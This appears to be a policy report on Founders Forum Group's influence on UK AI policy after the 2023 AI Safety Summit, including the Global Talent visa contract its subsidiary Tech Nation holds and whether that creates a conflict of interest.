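On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected that it focused on remote dangers from frontier systems while the companies building those systems tried to shape the rules. They said people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names Amnesty International, Liberty and the unions Unite and Unison among the signatories.

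Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence with Clifford, told MPs that the split between present-day and existential risks was "massively oversold", and pointed to the published guest list. Clifford added that a session on social harms had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed working class. Berry also spoke to Connected by Data on the day the protest appeared.

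This answers part of the complaint. The guest list included the AI Now Institute, which signed the protest, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work on existing harms. But it included no trade union, and a demonstration of bias against working-class users is a poor substitute for inviting workers' representatives.

Hector Zenil, who founded a healthcare start-up, told The Next Web (2023) that he feared large companies would dominate the event. The unions and campaigners complained that a few big companies were squeezing out small businesses. They agreed with the founders on this point but wanted much more attention to harm.

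Clifford replied that safety checks should fall on whoever builds the underlying model. He said a small company can't afford to train such a model and needs to know that the one it rents is safe. He rejected the charge that big companies had captured the process, saying they were the ones giving the government access to their systems. Companies that weren't building anything unusually powerful, he added, could carry on without new burdens.

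This is a good answer for a start-up that builds on somebody else's model. It works less well for Stability AI, which made its own models, or for a company that relies on open-source models, because restrictions on releasing them would affect that company too. Clifford told MPs that open source was one of the big questions the summit had left unanswered.

### What became of the requests

City AM asked the government to comment on the founders' letter but printed no reply in its article, *Tech leaders call on government to cultivate ‘AI ecosystem’*. Neither Clifford nor Mian mentioned the letter in answer to 103 questions from MPs the week after the summit. Its influence on the policies that followed therefore has to be judged mostly by who else wanted them and when work on them began.

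**Government purchasing.** The government has adopted much of this, but it had started before the founders wrote. BusinessCloud reported a batch of announcements in the week of the summit, including an AI tool for Jobcentre staff and £21 million to bring AI for scans to 64 NHS trusts. Officials could not have prepared these in the two days after the letter arrived. The government had also said in July that it would bring in private-sector experts to help civil servants with AI. Others had raised the subject too. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), a summary of a roundtable on 12 October, noted that public bodies would need more expertise to buy and use AI.

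The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 went further and recommended that departments run pilots and expand the ones that worked. Clifford, who wrote it, had invested in start-ups for 12 years and would have known without the founders' letter that they wanted customers. The advance market commitment for chips that Narayan described in 2026 is in line with the founders' preference for contracts over grants.

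**Public datasets.** The action plan also recommended opening at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers and companies, as part of a National Data Library that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. This partly met the founders' request for a large, curated collection with strict conditions on its use. The idea was already circulating and controversial before they wrote. UKTN mentioned their request alongside Palantir's bid for a £500 million NHS data contract, which had raised concerns about patients' privacy.

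**Training regulators.** In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. Of the founders' requests, regulator training had the quickest and clearest result and required the least change. The white paper had already made existing regulators responsible for AI, so they needed training. When MPs pressed Mian on whether the medicines regulator could do the job, he said the need to work on regulators' skills was "absolutely clear".

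Government policy on computing power changed direction twice. Mian told MPs in November 2023 that the government was building public supercomputers for researchers and thought it important to give businesses some access. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects, saying that its predecessor had never funded them. Within a year Starmer promised a large expansion, and Narayan was still offering start-ups computing power in 2026. The founders' 2023 letter can hardly explain both the cut and its reversal. The law firm Burges Salmon reported that start-ups in general wanted access to computing power, and cited government research showing that Britain had fallen from third to tenth in the world for computing capacity between 2005 and 2022.

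Two of the signatories' companies later lost some of their standing. Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024. His signature had carried the most weight on frontier AI because his company built general-purpose models and had a place at the summit. Builder.ai became insolvent in May 2025. Its failure is more relevant to the request that departments buy from start-ups, because a department that depended on Builder.ai would have had to find another supplier at short notice. The founders gave several good reasons for preferring contracts to grants, but they didn't discuss what a department should do when its supplier fails.

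## Talent visas and AI competitiveness: advocacy and a government role

In October 2023, the founders asked Sunak for a more flexible visa system. The company that organised their letter had a direct interest in visa policy because it had bought Tech Nation six months earlier. Tech Nation was assessing, for the Home Office, which technology workers were talented enough for a Global Talent visa.

### How the visa works

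The visa lets a leader or potential leader in digital technology work in the UK for up to five years. Applicants can be technical people, such as engineers and data scientists, or business people, such as investors in technology companies. They don't need a job offer, a minimum salary or a language test, according to the government's guide, *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*. The visa therefore suits founders, who have no employer to sponsor them. Once in the UK, visa holders can change jobs or run a company without telling the Home Office. Leaders can apply to settle permanently after three years and potential leaders after five.

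Most applicants go through two stages.

| Stage | Who judges it | Fee | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Tech Nation | £561 | 5 to 8 weeks |
| Visa | Home Office | £205 | 3 weeks from abroad, 8 weeks from inside the UK |

Applicants also pay a healthcare surcharge, usually £1,035 a year, so a five-year visa costs one person about £5,940.

At the first stage, the applicant sends evidence to the Home Office, which passes it to Tech Nation. The Stack's *Home Office looks for new global talent endorsement body* says the evidence should show a "proven track record of innovation", for example through grants, fellowships or places on accelerators. Tech Nation judges the evidence independently of the Home Office and takes no part in the later visa decision. Applicants it turns down can ask for a review. Winners of certain prizes skip the first stage.

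Tech Nation can't grant visas, but it can block almost any applicant without a major prize by refusing to endorse them. The immigration law firm Richmond Chambers notes that there is no limit on how many people Tech Nation can endorse.

The Home Office put the number of technology applicants at about 3,150 a year in October 2024 and about 4,000 in May 2025. Across all fields, including science and the arts, the government issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025. That was about the same as in 2024 and 10 per cent below the 2023 peak, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Between April 2020 and April 2023, endorsing bodies in all fields refused 4,769 of 17,012 applications (28 per cent). The law firm Reiss Edwards, which cites these figures from a Home Office evaluation, says nobody has published comprehensive figures for later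 years.

### From a lost grant to a Home Office contract

Tech Nation had judged technology applicants since 2014, but it relied on a government grant for much of its funding. On 31 January 2023 it announced that it would close at the end of March, because the government had awarded the money to Eagle Labs, a start-up incubator run by Barclays. Immigration lawyers feared that the technology route might close too. On 25 April Tech Nation announced that Founders Forum Group had bought it, and that it would go on endorsing applicants until the Home Office found a replacement. Kingsley Napley's *Better late than closed!* (2023) welcomed the news with obvious relief. (Kingsley Napley is a law firm that advises visa applicants, so it had some business at stake.)

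Founders Forum met George Freeman on the day of the announcement. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the Home Office, not his department, was responsible for the visa.

The interim arrangement lasted two years. In a first notice in early 2024, the Home Office estimated the value of a new contract at £7.5 million. By October, when it invited bids, it had raised the estimate to £11.68 million, within a range of £5.7 million to £15.4 million, according to the Home Office's *Global Talent Visa* (2024). Four small or medium-sized organisations bid. Technical quality counted for 55 per cent of the score, price for 35 per cent and "social value" for 10 per cent.

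Tech Nation won the Global Talent visa contract, which runs from 16 April 2025 to 15 April 2028 and which the Home Office can extend twice, by a year each time. The contract is worth £6.65 million before VAT, according to the award notice, *Global Talent Visa* (Home Office, 2025). That figure includes the possible extensions as well as the first three years, according to a parallel notice (Home Office, 2025).

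This is near the bottom of the expected range. The Home Office's estimate of applicant numbers had risen in the meantime, so Tech Nation probably offered a low price. The contract would pay Tech Nation about £1.3 million a year over five years, or roughly £330 per application if 4,000 people apply each year. Each applicant pays £561 at that stage. The Home Office has its own costs, but it appears to collect much more from applicants than it pays Tech Nation to assess them.

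Two of Founders Forum's meetings with ministers took place while bidding was open, from 8 October to 12 November 2024, and a third took place six weeks before the contract began. None of these ministers was at the Home Office, which ran the competition, and no record connects the meetings to the award.

The visa role has brought Tech Nation at least one other piece of government work. The Department for Business and Trade gave it a £72,500 contract to match foreign talent with British companies, partly through a "talent hub" at London Tech Week, which Tech Nation's owner co-organises. Stotles' *Talent-Company Matching Managed Service*, a copy of the contract notice, gives Tech Nation's experience of running the visa scheme as the reason for choosing it.

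### What Hoberman has asked for

Hoberman wanted more skilled migration before the group took on a visa role by buying Tech Nation in April 2023. In November 2022, a month after Sunak became prime minister, he called Sunak the "right man for the job" of supporting British technology. But he thought Sunak needed to communicate better that the country was open to skilled people from overseas, according to UKTN's *Brent Hoberman on IPOs, Rishi Sunak and Founders Forum’s future*. The visa role therefore can't explain his view, though he was already investing in start-ups.

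In an October 2023 letter, the founders asked the government to run the visa system "nimbly and pragmatically" to fill gaps in AI skills, but they didn't propose a change to any particular visa. They credited existing visas and tax reliefs with bringing talent and investment to British start-ups. They didn't mention in the letter, which Founders Forum Group published in full, that its organiser owned an endorsing body.

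In a speech at the City AM Awards, apparently in spring 2026, Hoberman called more specifically for "growth visas" to attract wealthy investors and said that "pulling up the drawbridge is economically insane". City AM reported that he also wanted many more founders to come from abroad. Dawson, the group's chief executive, is not known to have made a comparable statement.

His requests on tax have come mainly through Enterprise Britain, the campaign he co-chairs with Stephen Fitzpatrick, who founded the energy company Ovo. It launched in February 2026. Other founding members include Euan Blair, who founded the training company Multiverse, and Martha Lane Fox, Hoberman's co-founder at lastminute.com. City AM's *Top entrepreneurs demand ‘radical reset’ in new campaign* lists their main proposals:

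- reverse the government's changes to National Insurance, a tax on wages, and to the taxation of "non-doms", residents whose permanent home for tax purposes is abroad
- let employees cut their notice period to one month, and ban non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival
- use tax incentives to get pension funds and small investors to back British companies
- make it easier to pay executives more.

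Fitzpatrick said the campaign wasn't asking for lower corporation tax or looser employment laws. Some of its proposals would help employees, because shorter notice periods and no non-competes make it easier to leave an employer. They would also help start-ups hire from banks and large technology companies. The non-dom proposal would mainly benefit rich people with foreign ties, only some of whom invest in start-ups, so it is harder to present as a measure for start-ups in general.

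None of these proposals is specific to AI. Hoberman wants Britain to admit the people AI companies need and to tax their founders and investors less, which is largely what he recommends for keeping any fast-growing company in the country.

### What governments did about visas and tax

The Starmer government moved some way towards this on visas. In a ministerial statement on 20 January 2026, it said it would double the resources of its Global Talent Taskforce, which recruits exceptional people from abroad, and focus the team first on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Industrial Strategy and Global Talent Taskforce*, 2026). It would also refund some visa fees for people with skills in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors, and simplify the Global Talent visa. Three weeks later, Narayan told the group's audience about an AI stream for global talent, with refunds and faster visas. The government had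 already announced most of this.

Kyle, by then business secretary, launched the refunds in June. City AM's *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups* reported that he also planned a "concierge-style" service for founders. A company can claim up to £25,000 a year, with at most £5,000 for each recruit and their family, according to Vialto Partners' *New visa cost reimbursement and fast track expansion support announced*. The scheme covers technology, life sciences and clean energy, and funding is first come, first served. A company claiming the maximum for each recruit can cover five a year, which is useful for a start-up with 30 employees but a minor saving for one with 500.

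Hoberman isn't known to have asked for refunds, but others did. The science campaign group CaSE had pressed the government to cut visa costs for researchers. In *The UK must lower immigration costs for all researchers*, CaSE welcomed the January announcement as the government's first public admission that fees were a barrier to recruitment. City AM's *Top entrepreneurs call for reforms to boost UK startup scene* describes an earlier Startup Manifesto in which more than 250 entrepreneurs asked for simpler visas. Ives argued in *Visas for Visionaries*, an essay for the think tank Bright Blue, that minimum salary rules were unfair to start-ups, which pay people partly in shares. Because so many people asked for similar changes, it is hard to credit any one of them with the result.

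The government's record on tax is more mixed. It says its November 2025 budget made the biggest changes to entrepreneurs' tax incentives in a generation (*Chancellor kickstarts Britain’s new scale-up surge*), and Narayan boasted about its tax treatment of employees' share options. The founders had praised share schemes in 2023, but the budget came three months before Enterprise Britain launched, so the campaign can't have caused the changes. In August 2026, Helm, another founders' network, was campaigning against tax rises on dividends, capital gains and business assets, according to City AM's *John Caudwell and Stuart Rose blast ‘tax creep’*.

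Hoberman's "growth visa" has met more resistance. Ministers had been considering a visa for wealthy investors, but the government's independent Migration Advisory Committee opposed one on 17 November 2026 (The National, *Migration advisers reject call for UK investor visa*, 2026). The government can ignore this advice.

Immigration policy has become stricter in other ways. Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026) describes plans to make many visa holders wait ten years before they can settle, although the official guide still gives three or five years for Global Talent. Applications from skilled technology workers fell by 7 per cent in 2025 to 34,936, more than a third below their 2022 peak, according to City AM's *Skilled tech visa applications fall again despite AI talent push*. These figures predate the refunds, so they can't be used to judge whether the refunds work, but they show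 that the AI stream and the refunds are small exceptions within a system that was attracting fewer technology workers.

### Whether the group has a conflict of interest

The group has a conflict of interest because its co-founder argues for more skilled migration while the group runs part of a visa process and serves founders and investors who gain when companies can hire from abroad. That doesn't mean it has done anything wrong, but it raises the questions of whether these interests could affect who gets an endorsement and what safeguards would prevent this.

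The contract gives Tech Nation only a weak financial reason to be lenient. The Home Office described it as "volume-led", meaning its value depends on how many people apply. If the Home Office pays the same for a refusal as for an endorsement, Tech Nation gains nothing directly by endorsing an applicant. A reputation for generosity might attract more applicants over time, but Tech Nation could lose the contract in 2028 if it became known for endorsing anybody.

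The group's connections are a bigger concern. Some start-ups backed by Hoberman's fund will probably want to hire people who need this visa. His Founders Factory also runs accelerators, and a place on an accelerator can count as evidence of talent. Tech Nation could therefore have to judge applicants whose jobs or credentials come from its owner's associates. Endorsing bodies also help the Home Office write the criteria, so the group has some say in how talent is defined as well as in who is endorsed.

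The process has several safeguards. The Home Office agrees the criteria, publishes them and makes the final decision on every visa. Since August 2025 applicants have also had to use the Home Office's own form, so the department receives every application first. They previously used a form run by Tech Nation, whereas other endorsing bodies already used the official one, according to Tech Nation's *Global Talent Visa FAQ’s*. Tech Nation has a partnership with Fragomen, a law firm that advises applicants, but Tech Nation's *Global talent visa what to consider* states that the choice of lawyer does not affect the decision.

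It is less clear how Tech Nation assesses applicants from companies in which Hoberman's fund has a stake. The public contract notices contain no rule on this. The full contract may well include one, but bidders had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the tender documents. The lack of recent refusal figures also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether well-connected applicants do better.

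The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review* (2026) raised conflicts of interest in the Innovator Founder visa, a separate route for people starting a business. Some endorsing bodies on that route sell support services to the people they assess. Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance* reports that the committee wanted these bodies to sell such services only to people endorsed by another body. Founders Forum Group owns a law firm and a headhunting firm, so the same rule would make sense for it. There is no record of either business selling services to Tech Nation's applicants.

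The committee was much happier with Global Talent, which it found was "largely meeting its objectives". It estimated that people who arrived on that visa in 2022/23 would each contribute about £420,000 more in tax over their lifetimes than they cost the state. But between 8 and 21 per cent of them earned less than £12,571 in their second year, partly because of low pay in the creative industries. These estimates combine all fields, so they are weak evidence of how well Tech Nation chooses.

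Neither Tech Nation nor the group is known to have been accused of misusing the role, and no MPs or auditors are known to have criticised it. The complaints on record are about the criteria. In April 2026, Kingsley Napley supported the endorsement system in principle but argued that the criteria needed to change. Graves (2025), in *Tech Nation Wins Tender to Continue as Endorsing Body*, also hoped for a review of the criteria but praised Tech Nation's network of former applicants, many of whom now run or invest in start-ups.

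The best argument for the arrangement is that Home Office caseworkers usually can't judge whether a young engineer is unusually promising, so someone else has to. The Home Office required the endorsing body to be a leading expert in the industry, and such experts nearly always have friends and financial interests in it. Tech Nation had also endorsed applicants for nine years before Founders Forum Group bought it.

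This is a good argument for using Tech Nation's assessors, but a weaker one for Tech Nation having an owner whose chair invests in start-ups. UK Visas and Immigration's *Global Talent endorsing bodies* (2020), which the agency updated in July 2026, also lists Arts Council England, a public body with no venture fund. But the government seems fairly unconcerned about such interests. Alencar (2026) reported in *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time* that the government decided in August 2026 to let more than 100 companies recommend people for the visa. If those companies recommend people they want to hire, they will have a more direct interest in the outcome than Tech Nation usually does.
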